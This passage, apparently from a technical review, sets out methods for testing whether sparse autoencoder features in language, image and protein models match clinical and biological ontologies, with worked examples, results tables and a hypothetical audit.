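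Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images for the first test. In 2,933 pairs, the two pictures of a bird differ in one attribute, such as whether its breast is solid or spotted. In another 2,534 pairs, the second photo lacks one kind of object that appears in the first. They had already matched features to each attribute on ordinary images, either with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit or by choosing the best single feature. They then checked whether the matched features switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

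Let $x_p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ be the images in pair $p$ before and after the edit, and let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise. If $I_{\text{add}}$ is the set of features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, then over $P$ pairs

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left(\max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i(\hat{x}_p) - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i(x_p)\right), \qquad \text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

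Because of the maximum, a set counts as active if any of its features fires. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the attribute that the edit removes, so it should be negative. A perfect score is 2 when each edit swaps one attribute for another, and 1 for the photos, where edits only remove things and $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both sets of pairs, even though their matching scores had risen with dictionary size. This test therefore exposes chance matches that a large dictionary can produce.

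For trained TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary probably contains more features for things that accompany an attribute, and the best match is sometimes one of those. On the photos, TAPAScore also fell at the largest sizes for three of the four types of SAE, although they matched at least as well. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, improved up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall. These results are for CLIP, and the declines were mostly milder with DINOv2.

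The researchers rechecked a sample of edited bird pairs that had passed an automatic check and rejected about 11%. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also changed state in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the photos. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high enough to matter for a claim that a feature responds only to its own attribute.

### Building pairs of sentences from sibling concepts

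Text is easier to edit than images, and an ontology already lists suitable swaps. Two concepts with the same parent differ in a known way and share much of the rest of their meaning. A researcher could build a text version of the test as follows:

1. Choose two siblings, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes.
2. Collect sentences that mention one of them and would still make sense with the other. "Her mother has type 1 diabetes" is suitable, but a sentence that goes on to explain the cause of the disease is not.
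3. Replace the name and nothing else. Use several exact synonyms for each concept, so that a feature for one spelling can't pass.
4. Record the features on the last token of the name and on the next few tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, the edit can't affect earlier tokens.
5. Make a second set of pairs that keeps the disease and changes something that often accompanies it, for instance by replacing metformin with a drug for blood pressure. A feature for the disease should not change.

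Suppose the researcher rewrites 100 sentences about type 1 diabetes so that they are about type 2. Feature A, the match for type 2, fires on 5 of the original sentences and 92 of the rewritten ones. Feature B, the match for type 1, fires on 90 of the originals and 10 of the rewritten ones. The score is the rise in A's firing rate plus the fall in B's, or 0.87 + 0.80 = 1.67. A metformin feature would score about zero as a match for type 2, because the edit doesn't change which drugs the sentences mention.

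Another check is that a feature for the parent concept, diabetes in general, should fire both before and after the edit. If it stops firing when type 2 appears, the likely cause is absorption.

### Removing features from a model that assigns ICD codes

To remove feature $i$ from an activation vector $x$, a researcher subtracts its contribution and lets the model continue:

$$\tilde{x} = x - f_i(x)\,v_i$$

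Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation and $v_i$ is its direction. Subtracting from the original vector is better than running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, because errors in the reconstruction would also change the output.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) were early to apply this to an ontology, in *Beyond Label Attention*. They studied a 110-million-parameter model that assigns ICD codes to hospital notes. The model's attention mechanism highlights the tokens that matter most for each code. They removed the SAE features of those tokens, then compared the fall in the most likely code's probability with the total change in all the other codes' probabilities.

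| Removed from the highlighted tokens | Fall for the top code | Total change for other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.63 | 0.318 |
| The whole token | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 |
| Single dimensions of the activations | 0.575 | 2.11 | 0.273 |

Removing SAE features gave the best ratio, but removing the whole token did almost as well. When the researchers removed SAE features from all tokens instead of only the highlighted ones, the ratio fell to 0.005. Most of the precision therefore came from the attention mechanism, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether any particular feature matters for a particular code.

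The model often highlighted words such as "and", which seem irrelevant to a diagnosis. In a phrase about a wound reopening, one of the features active on "and" represented failure of wound healing. Wu and colleagues checked whether the code the model had highlighted such a word for was among the ten codes most affected by one of the word's strongly active features. It was in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for single dimensions of the activations. The model evidently stores information about a phrase on neighbouring words, so it may still use a feature that loses precision by firing there.

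A removal test can also miss a feature that matters, because if several features represent the same concept, the others may still supply the information after one is removed. It makes sense to remove the whole matched set and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of unrelated features of similar strength.

### RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes two tests that also measure side effects. The first, RAVEL, is a causal editing test. The researchers compute the SAE features for "Paris" and "Tokyo" in short prompts, then use a mask trained on labelled examples to select which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited features back into an activation vector, and the model continues from there.

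The cause score measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The final score is the average of the two. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, while a public SAE with about 65,000 features scored 0.71 in Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. A method similar to the supervised one also did best in *RAVEL* (2024), which introduced the test on Llama 2 7B. SAEs with frozen random parts have done about as well as trained ones on causal editing, so a good score doesn't prove that training found the model's own concepts.

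The mask can also choose many features without including the one that best matches the concept. For an ontology, the researcher should fix the features in advance and transfer only those. SNOMED CT's defining attributes would suit this test well. For example, a researcher could copy the features for the bacterium from pneumococcal to meningococcal meningitis, then check that the bacterium in the model's answer changes but the disease's location, the membranes around the brain, stays the same.

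Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced the second test, targeted probe perturbation. They train a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and rank the features for class $c$ by

$$I_j = (v_j \cdot w_c)\,(\bar{f}_{j,c} - \bar{f}_{j,\text{other}})$$

where $w_c$ is the probe's direction and the second factor is the difference in the feature's average activation between the class and other text. They then set the top $N$ features to zero. The score is the accuracy lost by the class's own probe, minus the accuracy lost by the other probes. If removing the features for nurses lowers the nurse probe from 0.95 to 0.65 and the others by 0.03, the score is 0.27.

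The SAEBench paper argues that removal is a stricter test than steering. Steering a few of a concept's features may change a model's behaviour, but removing the concept requires finding all the features that carry it. However, the SAEBench test measures the effect of removal on probes rather than on the model's own output, so it shows whether a dictionary isolates a concept in a few features, but not whether the model uses them.

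Chanin advises against using the test at all. On synthetic data with known features, its score at $N = 10$ had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered those features (−0.03). When $N$ was 50 or more, the score fell during training for every SAE tested. The 2024 paper found that scores rose on average, but over shorter training runs. RAVEL's final score varied very little between repeated runs, but nobody can check it on synthetic data because it needs a real language model.

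In SAEBench, most types of SAE became worse at isolating concepts as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and only Matryoshka SAEs improved. This resembles the result on edited photos and is another reason not to choose a dictionary size by matching score alone.

### Features for ICD chapters

The result of adding a feature means little without controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction can change the probability of some code. Wu and colleagues gave their coding model a blank input, set one feature at a time to an activation of 50, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. With one type of SAE, 928 features raised 3,449 codes by that much, but 768 directions from a random encoder raised 3,681.

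In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used much better controls. They took 8,617 discharge summaries, each with the ICD-9 code of its main diagnosis, and grouped the codes into 17 chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They studied five Qwen and six Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using mostly public SAEs. They chose features and settings on half of the summaries and measured results on the other half.

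For each chapter, the researchers averaged the activations over each note and looked for the single feature that best separated the chapter's notes from the rest. The best features had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Logistic regression probes reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so some single features did nearly as well as the probes. But for a chapter that makes up 5% of the notes, a feature with an AUC of 0.88 could still have an F1 of only 0.42.

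The features also responded weakly to the names of diseases. Of the ten best features for a chapter in the Qwen models, an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 fired on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". An average of 0.3 to 0.6 fired on notes from a neighbouring chapter, and almost none fired on text about geography, sport or food. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation described in a note, not just to its vocabulary.

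That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because a note has far more tokens than a diagnosis, giving a feature more chances to fire. According to the paper, all ten features fire on full notes "by design". If features fired on every note in their chapter and on only about 5% of other notes, their AUC would be at least 0.95, which is higher than any reported. A feature that usually doesn't fire on a disease's name would also do badly in the earlier tests on mentions and synonyms, even if it is a good detector for whole notes.

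### Steering towards the right chapter

For the causal test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues combined many features into one direction for each chapter $C$:

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{z}_C - \bar{z}_{\text{other}})$$

Here $\bar{z}_C$ is the average vector of feature activations on the chapter's notes, and $\bar{z}_{\text{other}}$ is the average on all other notes. The models read a note and chose its chapter from 17 lettered options. Just before the answer, the researchers added the direction for the correct chapter and measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed.

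Four controls each replaced one part of the procedure:

- **Shuffled labels:** They built directions from random groups of notes, to check whether the procedure creates useful directions even without real diagnoses.
- **Wrong chapter:** They added another chapter's direction, to see whether any push towards medical content would help.
- **Random directions:** They added random directions of the same length, to measure the effect of disturbing the model.
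- **Output direction:** They added the direction that most directly makes the model print the correct letter, to check that the chapter direction wasn't simply doing the same thing.

The last column of the table subtracts the effect of the random directions. In the model names, "pt" means pretrained only and "it" means trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Probability before steering | Change | Change beyond random directions |
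|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
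| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The effect is clear in the Qwen models and small or absent in most of the Gemma models. The confidence interval includes zero for Gemma-3-27B-pt and Gemma-3-27B-it. The last column can also overstate the effect. In Gemma-3-4B-pt, random directions lowered the probability by 0.035, which accounts for most of the 0.041 in that column. The output direction did not reproduce the effect, and in Qwen3-8B-Base it was almost exactly perpendicular to the chapter directions.

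The direction built from SAE features also worked better than a plain difference of means. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best gain was 0.038 with the SAE direction and 0.003 with the difference of means, at the same layer and over the same range of strengths. SAEs may therefore be more useful for steering than the earlier probe comparisons suggest.

Steering worked best about 60% to 85% of the way through the Qwen models, even though features separated the chapters almost equally well at every depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, varying the steering strength changed the correct letter's probability by up to 0.283 at one depth but only 0.022 at another where features separated the chapters similarly well. A researcher who picks a layer by its matching score may therefore find no causal effect there, even if the model uses the concept at another layer.

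These results show that later layers respond to the chapter directions. They are weaker evidence that the models rely on those directions without steering, because the researchers used the correct chapter to choose each direction, which gave the model a hint. Subtracting the direction lowered the correct letter's probability, which is some evidence of reliance, but a large subtraction can push an activation well beyond its usual range instead of just removing what was there. II-Medical-8B illustrates the difference between representing the chapters and using them to answer. Its activations separated the chapters clearly, but without steering it gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes.

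Steering also helped three models that wrote diagnoses as free text. On 1,624 notes per model, it added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Steering with random directions didn't help, and steering with the wrong chapter's direction made the results worse. The gain was statistically clear in one model (p = 0.001) and borderline in the other two (p = 0.047 and 0.080).

### Did clinicians prefer answers with stronger activations?

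Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the chapter directions predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered each of 38 questions about bones, joints and muscles three times, once with no assigned role, once as a matching specialist and once as a specialist in another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing the roles. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer in each pair for which the musculoskeletal direction was more active relative to the other chapter directions.

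Leaving out ties, this was right for 55.7% of 194 judgments, not clearly better than chance (p = 0.13). It was right for 66% of judgments on the half of the pairs with larger activation differences, and for 76% (38 of 50) on the top quarter. These p-values are probably too small because both raters judged the same pairs.

The roles could also explain part of the pattern. Activation differed most between answers with no role and answers from the wrong specialist. The raters disliked the wrong specialist's answers, some of which shifted towards that specialist's own field. Within each type of comparison, agreement rose as the difference in activation grew, but it stayed near chance for comparisons between no role and the matching specialist. The experiment changed the prompt, not the direction, so it supports using the direction to monitor answers more than it supports the claim that the direction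 affects them.

### From 17 chapters to thousands of codes

A feature for an ICD chapter gives almost no information about that chapter's specific codes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used chapters partly because they doubted that the models' features would distinguish individual codes, so their study leaves open whether the features can do so. The steering result is also for combined directions, so it doesn't confirm the single features even at the chapter level.

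A feature that detects a chapter can appear to match a specific code in that chapter, even if it doesn't distinguish that code from the others. Suppose a feature fires on all 1,000 notes in one chapter and on none of the other 7,617, and a code in that chapter applies to 10 notes. The feature's AUC for the code is 0.94, although its precision is 0.01. Within the chapter, the AUC drops to 0.50. Researchers should therefore compare specific codes with their siblings, both when measuring a match and when testing its effect.

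The chapter definitions are also in doubt. The prompt printed in the paper gives 11 of the 17 chapter names the wrong range of codes. For instance, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519, the ICD-9 range for respiratory diseases. The printed counts of notes per chapter add up to 9,217 instead of 8,617. If the experiments used this prompt, many answer options had names that didn't match their codes. If the labels used the same ranges, the AUCs would still describe real groups of codes, but some groups would have the wrong names.

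The 2024 coding study comes closer to specific codes, and its result is discouraging. Far fewer features than codes had a strong effect, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the features probably represent broader concepts than the codes do. But they tested only the last layer of an older, much smaller model. A direct test on a current model would remove the features matched to one code as the model processes notes with that code, and check whether the code's probability falls more than the probabilities of its sibling codes.

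## Finding the cause of a mismatch

A low matching score can come from the labels, the SAE dictionary, the model or the ontology, and each needs a different fix. Training a bigger SAE won't help if annotators missed half the mentions. It makes sense to check the labels first, because every other score depends on them. The next step is to compare the features with a probe, whose score is a rough upper bound on what a feature can score.

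| Sign | Likely cause | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Many of a feature's apparent errors look correct to a reader | labels | correct a sample by hand, then rescore the feature and the probe |
| The probe and the features all score low | labels or model | check the labels, add examples, then try other layers |
| The probe and a set of features score high, but no single feature does | dictionary: splitting or absorption | score the child concepts at several dictionary sizes |
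| The probe scores high, but no feature or set does | dictionary: no feature for the concept | measure how much of the probe's signal survives in the SAE's reconstruction |
| A feature has a clear meaning but matches no concept | the ontology's scope | look for the meaning in an independent source |
| A feature merges two concepts that the ontology separates | ontology or dictionary | train a probe to tell the two concepts apart |

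Several causes can apply to one concept, so it is worth finishing the tests even after one of them has found a fault.

### When the probe fails too

Hospital codes are a common source of bad labels. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that staff often copy codes from a patient's earlier stays or add them for billing. The note for the stay may not mention those diagnoses at all, in which case no probe could find them there, so they kept only the main code for each note.

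To look for label errors, a clinician can read the cases where the probe and the labels disagree most strongly. If the clinician usually agrees with the probe, label errors are probably causing the mismatch. Errors are more common in these cases than in the whole dataset, so the clinician should also read a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples. Noori's system, which guessed masked concepts from nearby words, ranked the right concept in its top ten 44% of the time for concepts that occurred in more than ten training notes, but only 8% of the time for those in one or two. Probing a model's activations is a different method, but it also has few examples of rare concepts to train on. One check is to train a probe for a common concept, such as diabetes, on equally few mentions. If that probe also fails, the rare concept's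 low score is weak evidence about the model.

If the labels are good and the examples sufficient, the researcher should try other layers and the tokens just after the mention, where models often store information. It also helps to ask the model directly which of two diseases the patient in a note has. If it can tell, it must represent the difference somewhere. If it can't, and probes fail at every layer, it probably doesn't draw the ontology's distinction.

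### How much of the concept the dictionary keeps

When the probe succeeds and the features fail, the probe's direction $w$ can help to show why. An activation $x$ is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and its error, so the probe's score $w \cdot x$ is the sum of a part from each. The share of the concept's signal that the dictionary keeps is

$$\text{kept share} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_C(w \cdot \hat{x}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}}(w \cdot \hat{x})}{\operatorname{mean}_C(w \cdot x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}}(w \cdot x)}$$

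where $C$ is the set of spans with the concept. Suppose the probe's score is on average 5 points higher on diabetes spans than on others. If the difference is 4.5 points when the probe reads the reconstruction, the kept share is 0.9. The dictionary still carries the concept, and the researcher should look for splitting or absorption. If the difference is only 1 point, most of the concept is in the error, where no feature can represent it. The share for a few common concepts gives a standard for comparison, because every SAE loses something.

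These losses can be substantial. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* compares how well a hospital-record model's own activations and its SAE features predict death. On one intensive-care dataset, using only information available before the outcome, the AUC was 0.914 for the activations and 0.836 for the features. On a second intensive-care dataset, the two were nearly equal (0.880 and 0.871).

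### Why rare concepts lack features

The best-known evidence on missing features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five strongest features on the last token. Claude described these features, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't.

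In all three dictionaries, a concept that occurs once in $N$ tokens had roughly an even chance of getting a feature if the dictionary had $N$ working features. Many features in the larger dictionaries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the dictionary of 34 million features had only about 12 million working ones. A dictionary would need around a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

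Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose a concept is present in a share $p_i$ of the activations. Each time it occurs, the SAE's loss is 1 if the dictionary has no feature for it, or the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

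$$p_i\,(1 - \lambda)$$

This saving is proportional to how often a concept appears, so the best dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most frequent concepts. A feature for a concept that appears in one token out of 20 saves 50,000 times as much as a feature for a disease that appears in one token out of a million.

An SAE can also use more than one feature for the same thing. If a model represents a quantity as a position on a circle, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding features that each cover a small part of the circle. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct things, because most of the remaining features represented a single common one. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they also let the distance from the centre vary, their SAEs stopped adding features early. A researcher who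 suspects this problem can check whether many features point in nearly the same direction.

A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The kept share would then be high even though no single feature matches.

Rarity also makes matching less reliable. Klotz and colleagues matched a feature to the attribute "purple underparts" in their bird images, but none of the four images they retrieved for it showed a bird with purple underparts.

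### SAEs trained only on medical text

If frequency decides which concepts get features, training the SAE on text where medical concepts are common should help. A disease that occurs once in 50 million tokens of web text might occur once in 50,000 tokens of clinical text. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also held for clinical text, the dictionary would need about 50,000 working features instead of 50 million.

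O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tried this with JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 195,000 medical question-answer pairs (50 million tokens). The SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs with similar sparsity. Less of their remaining error was a linear function of the model's activations, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer directions.

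O'Neill and colleagues' features included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. For comparison, they list Gemma Scope features such as "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". These are selected examples, and the F1 scores beside them measure how well a description predicts when the feature fires. "Often" scored 0.98, higher than taste sensations at 0.94, so the scores don't show that the medical features match an ontology better. O'Neill and colleagues didn't count matches with ICD or SNOMED CT.

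An SAE should also rebuild activations better on the kind of text it was trained on, and most of this text came from medical entrance exams, which differ a lot from hospital notes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats poor coverage of a concept in the training data as a separate source of failure. It warns that an apparent advantage of a new SAE design can come from its training data. A fair test would be to train two SAEs with the same design, size and number of tokens, one on general text and one on clinical notes, and count the SNOMED CT concepts that each matches.

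Training an SAE on domain text changes its dictionary but not the model. If a medical SAE has a feature that a general SAE lacks, the model already represented the concept, and the mismatch came from the general SAE's dictionary.

### Features that match no concept

The opposite mismatch is a feature that matches no concept in the ontology. In InterPLM, over 80% of the features had no Swiss-Prot label. To find out what activated them, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked for a description. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a description predicted activation was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.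 One feature without a label seems to detect a hexapeptide beta helix, a coiled structure found in proteins with different functions.

In other cases the feature matched a concept, but the database lacked a label for one instance of it. Feature f/436 fires on the peptidase S1 domain, including in a protein that doesn't have that label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro lists the domain for this protein, just as it listed the Nudix motif described earlier. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody had confirmed those sites. Simon and Zou chose these examples individually, so it isn't clear what share of a feature's false alarms are really missing labels.

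The mismatch seems broader in *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, which examines a model trained on sequences of clinical events from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database. The researchers used a language model to interpret the SAE's features and concluded that the hospital-record model had learned a clinical ontology distinct from ICD. The features are organised by prevalence, and some appear to represent whole syndromes (groups of findings that occur together). Others align with held-out groups of ICD diagnoses, so the two systems still have a lot in common.

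The remaining mismatches may come from the SAE rather than from ICD. SAEs favour frequent concepts whatever the model has learned, which could explain why the features are organised by prevalence. An SAE can also activate fewer features by using one for findings that usually appear together, which could explain the syndrome features. However, changing activations in the model measurably affected later features, which is evidence that the features affect its computation. To test whether the model's categories differ from ICD's, one could train probes for the ICD categories that no feature matches. If the probes succeed, the model also represents ICD's distinctions.

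### Describing protein features by geometry

A feature may look unlabelled just because the researcher consulted only one kind of ontology. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, described features of the smallest ESM-2 model by the shape of the protein where they fire. They took a window of 21 amino acids around each position and computed 44 measures, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many other parts of the protein are nearby. They then trained a classifier for each feature to predict where it fires, using these measures.

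The table gives the share of features for which each source of labels predicted activation better than chance, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The last column covers features that geometry predicted better than chance. It shows how many had an area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) above 0.6. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.01.

| Layer | InterPro, by amino acid | Geometry | Geometry with PR-AUC above 0.6 |
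|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 84% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 61% | 93% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 68% | 94% | 1.6% |

Geometry is related to nearly every feature but describes few of them well. In layer 4, which had the best results, 82% of the geometric descriptions had a PR-AUC below 0.3. A more lenient test alone can therefore reduce the share of unlabelled features from over 80% to under 10%. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* shows a similar problem with Gene Ontology labels. An enrichment test linked about 64% of SAE features to a label, but it also linked about 34% of the model's raw activations to one.

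The stronger geometric descriptions are more informative. Four features in layer 4 shared the InterPro label for a domain found in histidine kinases and the protein HSP90, but they fired on different parts of the domain, which had different shapes. In that layer, Setlur and colleagues could distinguish about 78% of the features that shared an InterPro label by comparing which measures each feature's classifier relied on. A useful control would be to train two classifiers for the same feature on different proteins, because they might also rely on different measures.

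Setlur and colleagues also tested the classifiers on proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, most of which have no database labels. On these proteins, 420 of the 10,240 features in layer 6 had a median PR-AUC above 0.5. AlphaFold, another AI system, predicted most of the structures, so the method partly compares one model with another. The researchers acknowledge this and repeated the analysis on a small set of structures measured in experiments.

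### Are unlabelled features discoveries or noise?

A coherent feature without a label may be noise, an accident of training with no stable meaning. This explanation is simpler than assuming the feature is something experts haven't noticed yet.

The accurate descriptions in InterPLM are only weak evidence that the features aren't pure noise. SAEs trained on text models with random weights also have features that are easy to describe. Claude also had Swiss-Prot's information about each protein when making its predictions, and Simon and Zou left out features that fired strongly on too few proteins.

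Kendiukhov examined this question in single-cell models, where 41% to 55% of the features had no ontology label. Between 95% and 98.5% of these unlabelled features belonged to a group of features that fire together and that also contained labelled ones. But the 6 to 12 such groups covered 96% to 99.5% of all features, so almost any feature would have passed this test. Kendiukhov concludes that most unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that this doesn't make them biologically meaningful.

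A feature can also be an arbitrary piece of something real. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied each have little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but together they span nearly the same subspace in every training run. In a synthetic model, SAEs recovered the space shared by a group of true features but divided it differently each time. An expert who named one of these pieces would be naming a division that changes from one training run to the next.

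Four tests can separate the possibilities:

1. **New seeds.** If the feature reappears in most runs, it is unlikely to be an accident. If only its region of the activation space reappears, the researcher should study the region as a whole.
2. **A model with shuffled weights.** If an SAE on such a model has the same feature, it comes from the input alone.
3. **A prediction on new data.** The researcher writes the description down first and then tests it on new examples, including near misses that should not activate the feature.
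4. **An independent source.** A second database, a laboratory experiment or experts who don't know where the feature fires should confirm that the examples have something in common.

The first three tests can rule out noise, but passing them doesn't show that a feature is a discovery, because a feature for the word "often" would pass the first and third. The fourth test is the most important, and it usually shows that the feature represents something already known. InterPro already had the labels that Swiss-Prot lacked, and the four kinase features divide up a known domain. Before calling a feature a discovery, a researcher would also have to search the literature and find no mention of what it represents. Most unlabelled features are probably surface patterns, narrower versions of known concepts, or known concepts that one database leaves out.

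### Training features to fit the ontology

One can build the ontology into the SAE instead of searching for matches afterwards. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Gene Ontology and the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. It reserves one feature for each chosen concept and leaves the others free. A probe trained on labelled proteins sets the direction of each reserved feature's encoder vector, and the reconstruction loss can change only the vector's length. An extra loss term penalises directions that conflict with the ontology's relations, such as is-a. When the probe predicts that a concept is present, the method raises the reserved feature's activation to at least the average of the free features, so that the SAE uses it.

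The table shows how well each method predicted protein functions, averaged over the three branches of the Gene Ontology.

| Method | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on TopK SAE features | 0.565 | 0.379 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.751 | 0.522 |
| ProtSAE | 0.797 | 0.487 |

ProtSAE is far better than the ordinary SAE and reconstructs the activations about as well. It has a higher AUC than the plain probe but a lower area under the precision-recall curve, which is usually the more useful measure for rare concepts. Liu and colleagues also used the reserved features to steer ESM-2. When they activated these features while the model filled in half-hidden protein sequences, the results were structurally closer to natural proteins with the intended function.

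The match is no longer evidence about what the model learned on its own, because the labels determined when each reserved feature fires. Each of these features is a probe that also takes part in reconstruction. A high score on new proteins shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the concept, which an ordinary probe would also show, but not that the concept is one of the units the activations naturally divide into.

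When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction loss turn the reserved directions, reconstruction improved slightly but AUC fell sharply. This suggests that the directions that best rebuild the activations differ from those that best predict Gene Ontology concepts.

Guided features are a sensible choice for monitoring or steering a known concept. To audit what the model has learned, a researcher could leave some concepts out of the guidance and check whether the free features match them. The is-a relations can still pass on information from the guided concepts, so leaving out a whole branch of the ontology would be safer.

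### An audit from scores to verdict

Suppose a researcher is checking whether a language model has a feature for "harbour lung", an invented disease of dock workers. The SAE has 65,000 features and was trained on general web text. The reporting set has 10,000 spans, and 200 of them are labelled "harbour lung".

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician rereads a sample of the labels | precision 0.95, recall 0.90 | even a perfect feature would have an F1 of only 0.92 |
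| Best single feature | F1 0.48 | no match at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Best single word | F1 0.47 | the feature may detect only that word |
| Best set of three features | F1 0.55 | splitting explains little of the gap |
| Probe | AUC 0.98, F1 0.86 | the activations contain the concept |
| Kept share | 0.30, against 0.90 for common diseases | the dictionary has lost most of the signal |

Label errors can't explain the score of 0.48, because a perfect feature would still get 0.92 with those errors. The probe's F1 is much higher than the best single word's, so it must be using more than the disease's usual name. The best feature scores 0.38 below the probe, and combining three features recovers only 0.07 of that gap. Together with the low kept share, this suggests that the dictionary lacks a proper feature for the disease.

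The mismatch probably arises because the disease is rare in the SAE's training text, occurring about once in 50 million tokens, compared with once in 20,000 tokens of hospital notes. To test this, the researcher trains a new SAE of the same design and size on the same number of tokens of hospital notes, and retrains the original on web text as a control. The control's best feature again has an F1 of 0.48. The new SAE's best feature fires on 230 spans, 168 of them labelled, for an F1 of 0.78. Two more seeds give similar results.

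Of the 62 false alarms, 40 fall on the 50 spans about "tar lung", a sibling disease with similar symptoms. If the two diseases counted as one concept, the feature's F1 would be 0.87. A probe trained to tell harbour lung from tar lung has an AUC of 0.96, so the model represents the two diseases differently. These 40 false alarms therefore occur because the new dictionary merges the diseases, not because the ontology separates diseases that the model represents as one.

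The model represents harbour lung, so the mismatch comes from the two dictionaries. The general dictionary lacks the concept, and the medical one has a feature that is slightly too broad, which belongs in the mapping as a narrowMatch. Reporting only the first F1 would have suggested that the model represents little about the disease beyond its name. These results don't show whether the model uses this representation. To test that, the researcher would have to remove the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers about harbour lung get worse.
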